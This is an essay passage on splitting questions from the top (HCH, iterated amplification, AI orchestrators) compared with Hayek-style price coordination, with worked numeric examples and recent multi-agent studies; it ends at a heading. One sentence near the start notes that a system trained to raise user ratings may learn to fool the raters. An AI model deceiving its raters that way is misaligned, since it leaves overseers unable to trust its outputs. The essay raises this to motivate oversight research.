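# Dispersed Knowledge, Markets and the Top-Down Splitting of Questions

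## Splitting questions from the top and coordinating by prices

Question decomposition is a way to answer a question that is too large for one person or AI model to answer well in a single pass. An asker, either a person or a model, splits the question into sub-questions, sends each one to a separate answerer and combines the replies. Offices and research teams do something similar every day. AI safety researchers took it up because they hoped it would let people supervise AI systems on tasks that no person can judge as a whole.

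To train a model on a task, a developer needs some measure of how well it is doing. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sorted tasks by where that measure can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can supply the right labels for photographs. Neither method works for setting economic policy or guarding a large computer network, because no single person can take in enough of the situation to judge a decision, and the results take years to appear. Developers then tend to use a measurable substitute, such as users' ratings, and a system trained hard to raise its ratings may learn to fool the raters.

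Their example is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. A person's snap judgement may be poor, and real outcomes arrive about ten years late. So the asker splits the choice into smaller questions about which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The question of usefulness splits again into which routes and groups of riders each design serves badly, how many passengers are likely and what delays are usual. Cost splits into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Each split brings the questions closer to ones a person can check. Whoever combines the answers still has to make the value judgements, such as how much disruption a faster journey is worth.

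### A tree that adds eight numbers

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people can break hard thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks. The term comes from Ought, a non-profit research organisation that set out to test the idea. Ought (2018) described tasks small enough for agents "who don't know the big picture". Ought's *Factored Cognition* gives the motive: if a model's reasoning consists of steps that people understand, they can supervise those steps and need not rely on the final result alone.

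The purest version dates from January 2016, when Paul Christiano, the first author of the transit example, described HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person can put questions to a machine that answers exactly as she would if she had access to the same machine. She can therefore consult a copy of herself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Nobody can build this, but Christiano offered it as a precise definition of the judgement a person would reach with unlimited help. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* treats HCH as the limit, as *n* grows without bound, of a buildable system in which each worker has 15 minutes and the whole tree may use at most *n* calls to workers.

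Suppose that each copy in a small tree can add only two numbers, and the question is the sum of 3, 8, 5, 1, 9, 2, 6 and 4. The copy at the top asks one copy for the sum of the first four numbers and another for the sum of the last four. Neither of those copies can add four numbers directly, so each asks two more copies to add a pair. The four copies at the bottom return their sums, and each copy above adds the two sums it receives.

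```
                     38
            17                21
        11       6        11       10
      3 + 8    5 + 1    9 + 2    6 + 4
```

Seven copies have each done one addition. One reviewer can check the whole answer by checking seven additions of two numbers, or seven reviewers can check one each. The copy at the top does not need to read the list. Ought's scheme lets workers pass on a pointer, a reference to data that the next worker can open or pass on unread. Pointers could in principle let people with 15 minutes each deal with a book.

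The same tree also shows how information might be lost. Suppose the numbers are invoice amounts, and the copy who adds 9 and 2 notices that the supplier has already refunded the 2. She was asked only for the sum, so the correct answer is still 11. She could add a note about the refund if the format allows notes and she guesses that the refund matters to someone two levels up, whose purpose she has never seen.

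In Ought's taxonomy, each worker also gets a budget of calls, decides how much of it each sub-question may use, and gets back whatever the answerers don't use. The budget is a little like money, but the asker allots it, and in the basic scheme a worker who finds something worth a closer look cannot bid for more.

### Training a model on the tree

In the example above, a full tree roughly doubles in size with each added level. Iterated amplification gets the benefit of a deep tree without building one. A developer trains a model to imitate a person helped by copies of the model, then repeats the process with the improved model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(*M*) as a person answering questions with access to a model *M*, and describes the procedure as repeatedly training *M* to imitate Amp(*M*).

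In Christiano and colleagues' version, a person receives a question *Q* and thinks of a useful sub-question *Q*₁, which the current model answers with *A*₁. After *k* such exchanges, the person writes a final answer *A*, and the model trains on the pair (*Q*, *A*). A second model learns to imitate how the person chooses sub-questions and combines the answers, so the developer needs far less human time.

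Simplified into separate rounds, the process for the eight numbers starts with a model that answers at random, so the person adds pairs unaided and the model learns to add pairs. The person then takes four numbers, asks the model to add each of two pairs, and adds the replies. The model trains on the question and the total, and learns to sum four numbers in one step. One more round extends this to eight numbers, after which a single call returns 38 without anyone having to assemble seven people.

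The 2018 experiments included a task almost exactly like this. The model was given a table that assigned a value to each string of six binary digits, and had to sum the values of all strings matching a pattern with some digits left blank. The decomposition fills the first blank with 0, then with 1, and adds the two results, so a pattern with three blanks produces the eight-number tree. Across five toy tasks, iterated amplification learned almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 queries about how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples.

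Those results show that the training loop is stable, but they are not evidence that people can split real questions, because a hand-written program did the splitting, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. They also concede that solving the parts of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it whole, but they consider this tolerable for two reasons. The collaboration only has to help a little, since the model can still learn from ten copies that together do 10% better than one. And because the model trains on questions and final answers, it could learn a more holistic method than the tree of subquestions used to produce those answers.

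### Orchestrators

The structure proposed between 2016 and 2018 is now common throughout commercial AI. An orchestrator is an AI agent that plans a job, assigns its parts to other agents and collects the results. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim et al., 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a central planner turns a request into a graph of subtasks, with arrows showing which subtasks need another's output, and the other agents stay idle until the planner calls on them.

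Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells several products built this way. In its research tool, a lead agent analyses the user's question, chooses a strategy and sends out sub-agents to search in parallel, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes a programming tool that runs tens to hundreds of sub-agents on one job. The programmer Jarred Sumner used it to translate about 750,000 lines of the software project Bun from one programming language to another in eleven days, with two reviewing agents on each file and 99.8% of the existing tests passing. Splitting from the top works on some very large jobs, at least where tests can check whether the pieces fit.

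HCH was designed to produce trustworthy judgement, whereas firms now use orchestrators mostly for speed and capacity. He and colleagues credit central control with greater coherence across the whole system, clearer accountability and better allocation of agents than decentralised systems achieve. They take this from earlier literature, and their own experiments concern how people and models revise plans. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with an orchestrator for most uses but acknowledges a weakness. If an agent checking security finds a flaw that matters to an agent checking the software's architecture, the finding has to go through the orchestrator, which must recognise that it matters. Details often disappear after several handoffs.

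Splitting also costs money. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* estimates that these systems usually process three to ten times as much text as a single agent, because agents duplicate context and spend effort on messages and summaries. By October 2026, Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) was advising customers to merge many of their sub-agents back into one. *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports the reason, which is that every handoff is a summary that loses some information. A single agent that keeps track of the whole job is therefore an alternative to both a planner and a market, unless the job is too large for one agent or the relevant knowledge is held by agents that belong to different people.

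### What changes under prices

In planned assignment, an orchestrator decides what needs doing and who does it. When prices coordinate the work, each agent sees an offer and decides whether to take it. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices let people act on knowledge they could never send to a planner. Market-like schemes are meant to achieve the same effect. They include any arrangement in which agents choose what to contribute in response to bids, payments or stakes, with or without real money.

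Take the transit question again, with twenty agents that have each read different files about the city. A planning asker gives the maintenance estimate to agent 7. Agent 12 happens to hold the depot records, but this helps only if the asker knows it. Now suppose the asker instead offers 50 credits for the estimate. Agent 12 can do the job cheaply and accepts, while the others find the price too low for the work involved. The asker never learns why agent 12 was cheap, and does not need to. (The example flatters the market. It assumes that agent 7 does not wrongly believe it could do the job just as well, and that credits matter to the agents at all.)

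Some working systems fall between top-down splitting and coordination by prices. In one pattern from Anthropic's coordination guide, agents claim tasks from a shared queue, so they choose their work but nobody pays them. In another, agents read from and write to a common store of findings with no coordinator. Agents can therefore organise themselves without prices, and their success is not necessarily evidence that prices work.

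"Using a market" can also mean quite different things, depending on which of the asker's jobs the market takes over.

One use of prices is to judge an answer. Somebody has proposed that the first transit design is better, and the asker wants to know how far to believe it. Participants can bet on what the asker will conclude after hearing more, and the resulting price serves as a probability. Christiano's 2016 description of HCH included a variant in which a market predicts what the person would say. *AI safety via market making* trains one model to forecast a person's final view while another looks for arguments that would shift it.

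Markets can also divide work. The sub-questions already exist, and the market settles who takes each one and for what reward, typically by auction. Ought saw early on the need to allocate work, because real workers, unlike the copies in HCH, differ in background knowledge, motivation and ability. Its taxonomy mentions "dialog markets", in which the system occasionally evaluates in depth what reward a contribution deserved and learns to predict the result from evidence that is easier to obtain.

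The remaining job is to draw out facts that nobody asked for, such as the refunded invoice or an agent's knowledge that the city plans to close a bridge on the main bus route. An asker can't post an offer for a question that nobody has thought of, but can promise to pay agents for any facts or arguments that improve the decision, as an information market does. An auction for a fixed list of tasks makes no such promise, so it may miss the bridge closure just as a planner would.

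### Where the positions part

Dispersed knowledge means facts relevant to one decision that are spread across many people or agents. The dispute is over whether splitting a question from the top loses some of that knowledge, and whether a market-like scheme would keep it. The answer depends on four issues, and people who agree on one often disagree on the next.

One is how much knowledge its holder can put into words. Everything in an HCH tree travels as questions and answers, which leaves out tacit knowledge, which a person can use but cannot fully state. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* gives the example of the Indian mathematician, whose results came to him in flashes. Others could verify most of his claims through explicit steps, but it is doubtful that such steps could have produced them. A market might do better, because a trader can bet on a hunch without explaining it.

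Another difficulty is that a price is only a single number. It can show that many traders doubt the maintenance estimate without showing the asker what is wrong with it or how to repair the design. Whether that is enough depends on whether the asker wants only a verdict or also the reasons for it.

Bidding also requires agents to know how well they can do a job. Agent 12 should win the maintenance job because it is best placed to do it, but an overconfident rival can underbid it. So AI agents in a market need to be calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they state match how often they are right.

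The last question is how central assignment performs in experiments against agents that choose their own work. This has become more pressing as agents with different owners begin to meet, because an orchestrator can give orders to its own sub-agents but not to another owner's. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents taking on more tasks in shared codebases and markets, and considers it plausible that they will come to deal with one another more than people do.

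## Hayek's argument and the planners' reply

Hayek made his case for prices in a debate economists had been having since 1920 over whether a socialist state that owned the factories, mines and railways could decide sensibly how to use them. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) thought that much of the debate had started from the wrong problem.

If one person knew every resource in the country, every way of using it and what everybody wanted, finding the best plan would be a matter of logic. Economists had already worked out the conditions that such a plan must satisfy. The main one is that any two goods must exchange at the same rate wherever people use them. If a shipyard would give up a tonne of steel for two tonnes of timber, and a builder would give three tonnes of timber for a tonne of steel, both would gain from a swap, so the plan can still be improved.

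But no one has all these data. They exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate people. The problem for a society is therefore how to use knowledge that no one has in full, and an economist who takes the data as given assumes that this problem is already solved.

Hayek counted anyone who decides what to do with resources as a planner, so he did not object to planning as such. For him, the dispute was over whether one authority should plan for the whole economy (central planning) or many people should each make their own plans (competition). He thought the answer depended on whether it is easier to get the scattered facts to the authority or to give each person the extra facts they need to fit their plan to everyone else's.

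### Knowledge of time and place

Scientific knowledge consists of general rules, which are easy to pass on. Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts might command the best of it, though somebody would still have to choose the experts. He was more interested in knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One person knows that a machine is standing idle, and another knows of a surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supplies. His examples include a shipper who makes a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers. The shipper needs to know which ship has room this week, but need not know more about ships than a naval engineer does.

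Almost everybody has some knowledge of this kind that nobody else has, and it is hard to report. A central authority works from statistics, and compiling statistics means counting different things as if they were the same. A report might list 500 idle lorries when one of them is refrigerated, one is 300 kilometres from the nearest driver, and one needs a tyre that will arrive on Friday. A merchant with a load of fish needs to know about these differences, and the total leaves them out.

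Planners who see only totals will also underestimate how many decisions it takes to keep those totals steady. Hayek argued that the flow of goods stays steady because people make new arrangements every day, as when one supplier steps in at once after another fails to deliver. In his view, economic problems arise only from change. If nothing ever changed, a government could draw up one plan and keep to it. His argument therefore has much more force where circumstances change quickly than where they hardly change.

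Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot", who can act on local facts before they change. That solves only half the problem, because someone who knows one warehouse perfectly may know nothing of a shortage on the other side of the world. Almost any distant event could affect what they should do, but they need to know only how much harder or easier it has become to get the things they use, compared with the alternatives. They can respond to that change without knowing about the event or its causes.

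### The tin example

Prices supply that information, as Hayek showed with the example of tin. In his example, a new use for tin has appeared somewhere in the world, or a source of it has been lost. Tin users need to know only that some of the tin they used to buy is now worth more elsewhere and that they should use less, not which of the two events happened.

In a hypothetical example, a tin mine closes, its customers start bidding for other mines' tin, and the price rises from 20 to 26 a kilogram. Three firms use tin, and each can do without it at some cost.

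| User | Cost of doing without a kilogram of tin | At a price of 20 | At a price of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy maker | 22 | buys | changes to another metal |
| Cannery | 24 | buys | changes to glass jars |
| Solder maker | 40 | buys | buys |

The tin that the other users need comes from the toy maker and the cannery, who can spare it most cheaply. Nobody has told them to give it up, and neither has heard of the mine. The cannery's new orders then push up the price of glass, and a brewer who was about to move from cans to bottles decides to wait. The mine's closure has changed the brewer's plans through the prices of tin and glass. To get the same result by giving orders, a planner would need the figures in the second column of the table for every user of tin, then every user of glass, and so on. Under the price system, firms never have to share those figures, and a firm may not even have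 worked out its own until a higher price gave it a reason to.

Hayek compared the people in this process to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials. He claimed that tens of thousands of people would "move in the right direction" although hardly any of them knew the cause, but he did not think the result was perfect, and he added that the system works less well as prices become more rigid. The tin example also favours his argument, since tin is a standard product with many buyers and sellers. Economists later studied formally how much information a single price can convey when the product is less uniform.

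Bowles points out in *Friedrich Hayek's Economy of Knowledge* that a price, unlike a bulletin about tin, combines a message about scarcity with a motive to act on it. If the cannery had only read that tin was scarce, it would have had no reason to pay to change to glass. AI agents that are indifferent to credits would likewise have no reason to act on a price.

### Facts that nobody had yet

The 1945 essay is mostly about facts that somebody already knows. Hayek went further in a 1968 lecture, which Marcellus Snow translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002). There he described competition as a way to find facts that would otherwise remain unknown, or at least unused. We hold races and examinations because we do not know in advance who will do best. Hayek thought that competition in markets similarly has to uncover which goods are scarce, and even which things count as goods,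 although economists usually take these facts as given.

This weakens the idea that planners could get round the problem by asking everyone what they know. Hayek argued that people cannot list all their skills for a government agency, partly because much of their skill is a tacit ability to notice opportunities, which they can use only when prices show them where to look. In the tin example, perhaps no one at the cannery knew how to seal a glass jar cheaply until tin reached 26 and an engineer spent a month on the problem. A survey taken the week before would have missed the method, even if the engineer had answered honestly.

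Hayek also contrasted markets sharply with consciously managed organisations, where he claimed that only the managers' knowledge can have any effect. This is too strong as a description of firms, since employees use their own knowledge all day to carry out instructions. It is more plausible to make the weaker claim that managers' knowledge limits which tasks they think of assigning.

The discovery claim is hard to test, as Hayek admitted. If nobody knows the facts beforehand, we can't tell what share of them competition has found. An experimenter could hide known facts among the participants and see whether competition uncovered them, but Hayek thought this would hardly be worth the cost. He accepted comparing societies that use competition with societies that don't, and thought history had settled that test in competition's favour. This is weak support for a general theory, because the societies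 differ in many other ways. Experiments with hidden facts are more useful than he thought, and AI agents have made them cheap to run. They can show how well a scheme gathers knowledge that is already scattered among the agents, as in the 1945 argument, but they reveal much less about whether it would discover something new.

Hayek also acknowledged that the cost of competition is "considerable", and that a market produces less than a planner could if all knowledge were available at one point and someone could enter it into a computer. He thought the comparison unfair because no known method could bring the knowledge together, and he wanted people to judge markets against alternatives that exist.

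### Planning without prices

Ludwig von Mises had opened the dispute with a different objection. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) imagined a community that owns all the means of production and gives each citizen coupons for food, clothes and entertainment. Citizens can still trade with one another. If they exchange one cigar for five cigarettes, the authorities have to use that rate when they share out tobacco, or whoever receives cigarettes will lose by it. So consumer goods will have prices, and the community may even use money. But machines, steel and land belong to the community and never change hands, so no prices for them can form. Mises concluded that planners would be unable to compare the costs of different ways to make something.

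Suppose planners can build a footbridge with either 10 tonnes of steel and 400 hours of labour, or 40 tonnes of timber and 600 hours. Without prices, even engineers who know everything about both designs cannot tell which uses up less of what the community values. If steel costs 1,000 a tonne, timber 200 a tonne and labour 20 an hour, the steel bridge costs 18,000 and the timber bridge 20,000. If the price of steel rises to 1,300, the steel bridge costs 21,000 and the timber bridge becomes the better choice.

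Mises and Hayek gave different reasons why planning is difficult, though their arguments are often treated as one. Mises argued that planners lack prices because nobody trades the means of production. Hayek granted that a single mind with all the data could work out a value for each resource and use those values as a business uses prices, but he objected that no single mind has all the data.

Oskar Lange, a Polish economist and a socialist, replied to Mises with a scheme that had prices but no private owners of factories. In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, Lange (1936) proposed to find the prices by trial and error. As Jacek Kochanowicz describes the scheme in an introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, people choose freely what to buy in the shops, while a central planning board sets prices for steel, timber and every other input. Managers of state enterprises must take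 these prices as given, use the cheapest combination of inputs, and expand output until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for. The board then raises the price of whatever has run short and lowers the price of whatever is left over. Lange was grateful to Mises for forcing socialists to face the problem, and proposed putting a statue of him in the hall of the planning board.

Suppose the board starts steel at 100 a tonne. Managers order 1,200 tonnes, but the steelworks find it worthwhile to make only 900. The board raises the price to 120, and the shortage narrows as orders fall to 1,050 and output rises to 1,000. At 130 there is a surplus, with orders of 975 and output of 1,050. At 124 orders and output are both 1,020, so the board keeps that price.

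This was a better answer to Hayek than it may appear, because the board does not need to know why a factory wants steel or how a steelworks could make more of it. It sees only orders and output, and the local knowledge stays with the managers. Lange had in effect moved from planning by command to a market-like scheme in which a central office sets the prices. An asker who offers 50 credits for an estimate of maintenance costs, and raises the offer when no agent accepts, follows much the same procedure.

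Hayek replied that a board would be too slow. He thought the economic problem was mainly one of adapting quickly, so prices have to reflect today's circumstances. While the board is working towards 124, a furnace fails and cuts output by 100 tonnes at every price. The right price is now 132. At 124, managers order 1,020 tonnes and the steelworks deliver 920, so some factories go without, and they may be the ones that most need the steel. In an ordinary market, a buyer who badly needed steel could have offered more that same afternoon.

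His point about statistics applies here too. The board can announce a price for steel of a certain grade, but two traders can agree on a price for this particular load, slightly rusted and already at the right port. Kochanowicz reports that Hayek raised a further objection in 1940, about motives. The board has instructed managers to keep costs as low as possible, and somebody has to check that they do. To check properly, an inspector would have to work out what each factory's costs would have been under methods its manager did not try. That would take a great many inspectors, who would need much of the local knowledge the scheme was meant to leave with the managers.

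Lange returned to the subject in an essay on computers, which Mises Wire's *Allende's Central Planning Machine* dates to 1967. He said that if he were to rewrite his answer to Hayek, it would be "so what's the trouble?" He argued that a computer could solve all the equations in less than a second, which made the market look like a pre-electronic calculating device.

The computer removes the delay of repeated price changes, but it needs more information than the 1936 board did. In the steel example, the board saw only orders and output at the prices it had tried. To go straight to 124, a computer needs figures for how much every manager would order and every steelworks would produce at any price, and those figures must be updated whenever a furnace fails. Lange's faster arithmetic does not address Hayek's objection, which concerned where the figures would come from.

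### Brynjolfsson and Hitzig on AI in the firm

AI has reopened the dispute because it may be able to supply some of those figures. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI, meaning systems able to do all the cognitive work that people do, removes two obstacles to central control. It turns local knowledge into something that a headquarters can store and copy, and it lets the headquarters take in much more information at once. Their slides for the paper include the principle "Co-locate knowledge and decision-making." Hayek wanted to do this by moving decisions to where the knowledge is, but AI might make it easier to move the knowledge to whoever decides.

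Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. Everyone first chooses how much effort to put into things no contract can specify, such as learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. They then produce and divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that pays each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the parties could join. A manager who owns her café could earn something without the headquarters, which gives her a stronger reason to make the effort.

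Two numbers decide which form of ownership works better. The first, λ, is the factor by which the return on effort rises when the headquarters directs both cafés together. The second, α, lies between 0 and 1 and is the share of that return, for a single café, that a manager could obtain without the headquarters. Write *V* for the return on a manager's extra effort when she works with the headquarters and one café. The part of her incentive that depends on ownership is then

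- λ*V*/6 if the headquarters owns both cafés, and
- *V*/6 + α*V*/2 if she owns hers.

The first is larger when λ > 1 + 3α. This condition is enough to make central ownership better overall, because the headquarters also has more reason to invest when it is the owner. If α is 0.2, the condition holds when coordination raises the return by more than 60%.

Hayek's argument enters the model as the assumption that a café is useless without its manager's local knowledge and that she cannot transfer it. When headquarters bargains with one manager, it then gains nothing from also owning the other café, so λ drops out of the comparison. Her incentive is *V*/6 under central ownership and *V*/6 + α*V*/2 under local ownership, so local ownership is better whenever she could earn anything alone. Once AI makes the knowledge transferable, λ matters again and central ownership may be better.

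The other obstacle is capacity. With *N* similar cafés, of which the headquarters can keep track of only *K*, central ownership is sure to be better if

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

For 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, a headquarters needs a λ of about 6 if it can follow 20 of them, and about 1.2 if it can follow all 100. AI systems that read thousands of pages at once and look up records as needed increase *K*.

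The algebra shows what would follow if local knowledge became transferable. Whether it will is an empirical question, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig offer two kinds of evidence. Software now learns skilled employees' working habits from transcripts and other traces of their work, and retail chains have been taking decisions away from their branches for decades. In the 1980s, a system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies set when each shop should mix dough, call in extra staff and give away free samples. Walmart linked its stores to its head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers began deciding what each store would stock. These are good examples, because Hayek would have left such decisions to someone on the spot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite the market share of the four largest American retailers, which has grown from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. This is weaker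 support, because a chain can grow while leaving its managers considerable freedom, and much of the growth came before today's AI.

They accept that some decisions would stay local. Models have less data on rare situations, distant controllers may react too late, and the law can require a particular person to decide. They also expect local decisions to do better in turbulent periods, which agrees with Hayek's view that the difficulty comes from change.

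In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb replies that knowledge could just as well move in the other direction. Headquarters also have unwritten knowledge, about marketing and supply chains, while many of a franchise's local decisions are already written in its manual. A restaurant owner with a capable AI system could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention this possibility, but think headquarters will keep the advantage wherever the parts of a business depend heavily on one another. Goldfarb also has "quibbles" about the step from a model of one firm to conclusions about Hayek and socialism. That step is large, because the model contains no consumers choosing among competing firms and no unknown products to discover.

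### Planning a whole economy with AI

Martin Sandbu, the European economics commentator of the *Financial Times*, took that step in August 2026. INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026) includes an extract in which Sandbu suggests that AI could be the "handmaid" of a planned economy, which had never been remotely realistic before. AI might do without price information altogether, by predicting who wants what and who can make it at what cost. This proposal goes further than using AI to find Lange's prices more quickly.

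The finance professor Craig Pirrong quotes that prediction with scorn in Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*. One of his objections is that much of the information is private. Firms already struggle to learn what their own employees know, and they design accounts and pay schemes partly to draw it out. Another is that the information keeps changing, as when a machine breaks or a worker finds a better way to run it, while an AI system has only the history in its training data. Current systems can look up live records as they work, which narrows this second objection, but it still applies to whatever nobody has recorded.

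Sandbu expects AI to learn about preferences and costs from vast numbers of transactions. Pirrong points out the most damaging problem with this. If AI allocated the resources instead, those transactions would stop, and AI could no longer learn from their prices. Walmart's head office can plan so well partly because customers still choose what to buy. Lange kept a free market in consumer goods, so his board would still have had that information. A planner who abolished prices altogether could run trials or ask people what they wanted, but would need a way to get honest and careful answers.

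Pirrong himself gives an example of something close to Lange's scheme working. In much of the United States, a central operator runs the electricity market. Power stations submit offers and buyers submit bids for each location and each hour, sometimes for intervals as short as five minutes, and a computer program works out which stations should run. Prices can change fast enough to meet much of Hayek's complaint about delay. The calculation is central, but each station judges its own costs and expresses them in its offer. Central calculation can therefore make use of dispersed knowledge, provided that those who have the knowledge keep submitting offers and bids.

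In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi dispute the picture of AI as a mind that could stand above the economy. They class large language models with markets and bureaucracies, as ways of organising relations among people. Someone who consults a model is dealing indirectly with the many people who wrote its training text. On this view, a planning office equipped with AI is still a bureaucracy and has the usual problems of one. The comparison also suggests that such an office would have a large part of what Hayek called scientific knowledge, because a language model draws together what a great many people have written down. It would be less likely to have local and temporary knowledge, such as which steamer has room this week, because people write that down only when they have a reason to.

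### The knowledge claim and Hayek's politics

In the 1968 lecture, Hayek used his argument about how knowledge moves to oppose incomes policies, the pursuit of "social justice", and the power of trade unions to hold relative wages fixed. These conclusions need further premises about fairness and how governments behave, so a reader can accept everything in the tin example and still reject the conclusions. Hayek noted in 1945 that people with different politics had begun to agree that prices are useful. He cited Lange, and also Leon Trotsky, who thought economic accounting "unthinkable without market relations".

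In *Friedrich Hayek and the Market Algorithm* (2017), Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi admire Hayek's account of the market as a system that processes scattered information, and they think it is more relevant now that computers set prices and place orders. But they deny that it justifies his confidence in largely unregulated markets. People responding to local information may reach a good outcome, but nothing in the account guarantees that they will.

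Two changes to the tin example show how the price system can fail. Suppose that the price reaches 26 because speculators expect it to reach 30, though no mine has closed and no new use has been found. The cannery switches to glass as before, but this time the switch is a waste. Or suppose that a mine poisons a river. The people downstream know this, but unless a court or a tax makes the mine pay, the price of tin will not reflect the damage, and the toy maker will keep buying at 20. If a government taxed the pollution, it would correct the price, and the users of tin could then respond to it as Hayek described.

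## The case that top-down splitting loses knowledge

Hayek wrote about who should decide how to use resources such as tin and ships, never about splitting questions. To apply his argument against question decomposition, a critic has to treat the asker as the planning authority and the answerers as the people on the spot. The critic can then point to three ways knowledge is lost. An asker never requests a fact it does not suspect exists. An answerer who sees only a sub-question does not know what the answer is for. Whoever combines the answers may drop details that mattered.

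Some of this argument comes directly from Hayek's points about statistics and about skills that people cannot spell out for a central agency. He also thought that people with local knowledge need prices to coordinate their plans with everyone else's, and a sub-question on its own may not give an answerer that guidance.

The rest of the case is an analogy with markets, and it has weak points. Any number of people can use the same fact, whereas a tonne of tin can go to only one user. An asker can send follow-up questions. The copies in an HCH tree share one set of goals, unlike the firms in a market. So the critic needs evidence from people and AI systems answering questions, and most of what is useful dates from 2025 and 2026.

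### Facts nobody asks for

Suppose a city has to repair two bridges and asks which to close first. Two hundred people each hold one fact about the city, and three of these facts matter to this choice. An inspector knows that a joint on South Bridge has begun to slip. A coach driver knows that school coaches are too tall for the railway arch on the way to South Bridge, so they depend on North Bridge. A hospital porter knows that the emergency department will move next to North Bridge in May. All three facts are reasons to close South Bridge first, but the published traffic counts are a reason to close North Bridge first.

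An asker with no idea who knows what might put 20 questions to 20 people at random. On average the answers will contain 20 × 3/200 = 0.3 relevant facts. The chance of missing all three is

(180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198) ≈ 0.73,

so the asker hears at least one of them about 27% of the time. It hears all three less than once in a thousand attempts, and would need to question 159 people for an even chance of doing so.

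Assuming random choice is unfair to the asker, since nobody competent would choose that way. Any engineer would ask the inspector about the condition of the bridges. If the other 19 questions still go out at random, the asker gets about 1.2 relevant facts on average, but has only an 18% chance of hearing from the driver or the porter. A better asker finds more of the facts it suspects, but still has no reason to ask about the height of coaches.

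Now suppose the city publishes the whole question and offers to pay for facts that affect the decision. Each volunteer stakes 10 credits. She loses them if her fact makes no difference, and otherwise gets them back with 40 more. Leaving aside the value of her time, she should expect to gain by coming forward if she thinks her fact has more than a 20% chance of mattering. The driver can now mention the arch even though nobody at the city has thought of coaches.

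The scheme uses up attention because all 200 people have to read the question. Suppose it takes each person 2 minutes to read it and think about their own fact, 5 minutes to write the fact down if they come forward, and the city 5 minutes to consider each fact submitted. Suppose too that the three people with relevant facts come forward, along with 20 who wrongly think theirs matter.

| Method | Holders' minutes | City's minutes | Relevant facts | Minutes per relevant fact |
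|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask 20 people at random | 140 | 100 | 0.3 | 800 |
| Ask all 200 | 1,400 | 1,000 | 3 | 800 |
| Invite volunteers with stakes | 515 | 115 | 3 | 210 |

Using volunteers takes 630 minutes in total, compared with 240 for the 20 random questions, but produces ten times as many relevant facts. However, the time needed grows with the number of questions. If the city publishes 50 a week, each of the 200 people spends 100 minutes a week reading them, and nearly always has nothing relevant to offer. It would then make sense to pay somebody to do a planner's job and send each question only to the people likely to have relevant facts.

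Much of the improvement also comes from publishing the question, which a planner could do without a market. The payment encourages people to respond, while the stake deters those who have little to add. Without the stake, all 200 might write in, and the city would again face 1,000 minutes of reading. The example also assumes that the driver can see why her fact matters.

There is good evidence that AI askers miss facts they could have learned by asking. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) had models build AI agents for business jobs such as checking invoices. A simulated client described each job in broad terms and gave specifics only when the builder asked. Claude Opus 5 drew out 65% of the relevant points, the most of any model. People, who could use an AI assistant to help them build, drew out 83%. Builds based on more of the client's knowledge tended to score higher,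 but mostly because stronger models were better at both questioning and building. Among models of similar strength, the link was weak or absent. Because the rules kept the client from volunteering anything further, the experiment does not test whether a paid client would have supplied what the askers missed.

Letting the holders of dispersed knowledge talk to each other does not ensure that they combine it. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave groups of AI agents 65 decisions. In one, four agents must choose a hill, a town or a city as a place of safety. The facts they all have make the hill look like a poor choice. Each agent also has one fact of its own, such as that a dam upstream is about to release water, and together these facts show that the hill is right. Nobody tells the agents that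 the others have different facts. Across 15 models, the groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, against 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. In small sets of tasks with GPT-4.1, groups of three chose correctly 51% of the time and groups of seven only 2%.

*Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, who found that human groups also discuss facts they all know much more than facts only one member knows.

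These groups had neither an asker nor payments, so their failure is evidence against relying on people to volunteer facts unprompted, but is little evidence about markets. Rules imposed from above helped a great deal. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 groups were right only 4% of the time in free discussion. When Li and colleagues made every agent disclose all its facts at the start, accuracy rose to 93%. It rose to 80% under a lighter rule that had each agent share one or two facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Full disclosure takes little reading among four agents with a handful of facts each, but in the bridge example it takes the city 1,000 minutes.

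### Answers without a purpose

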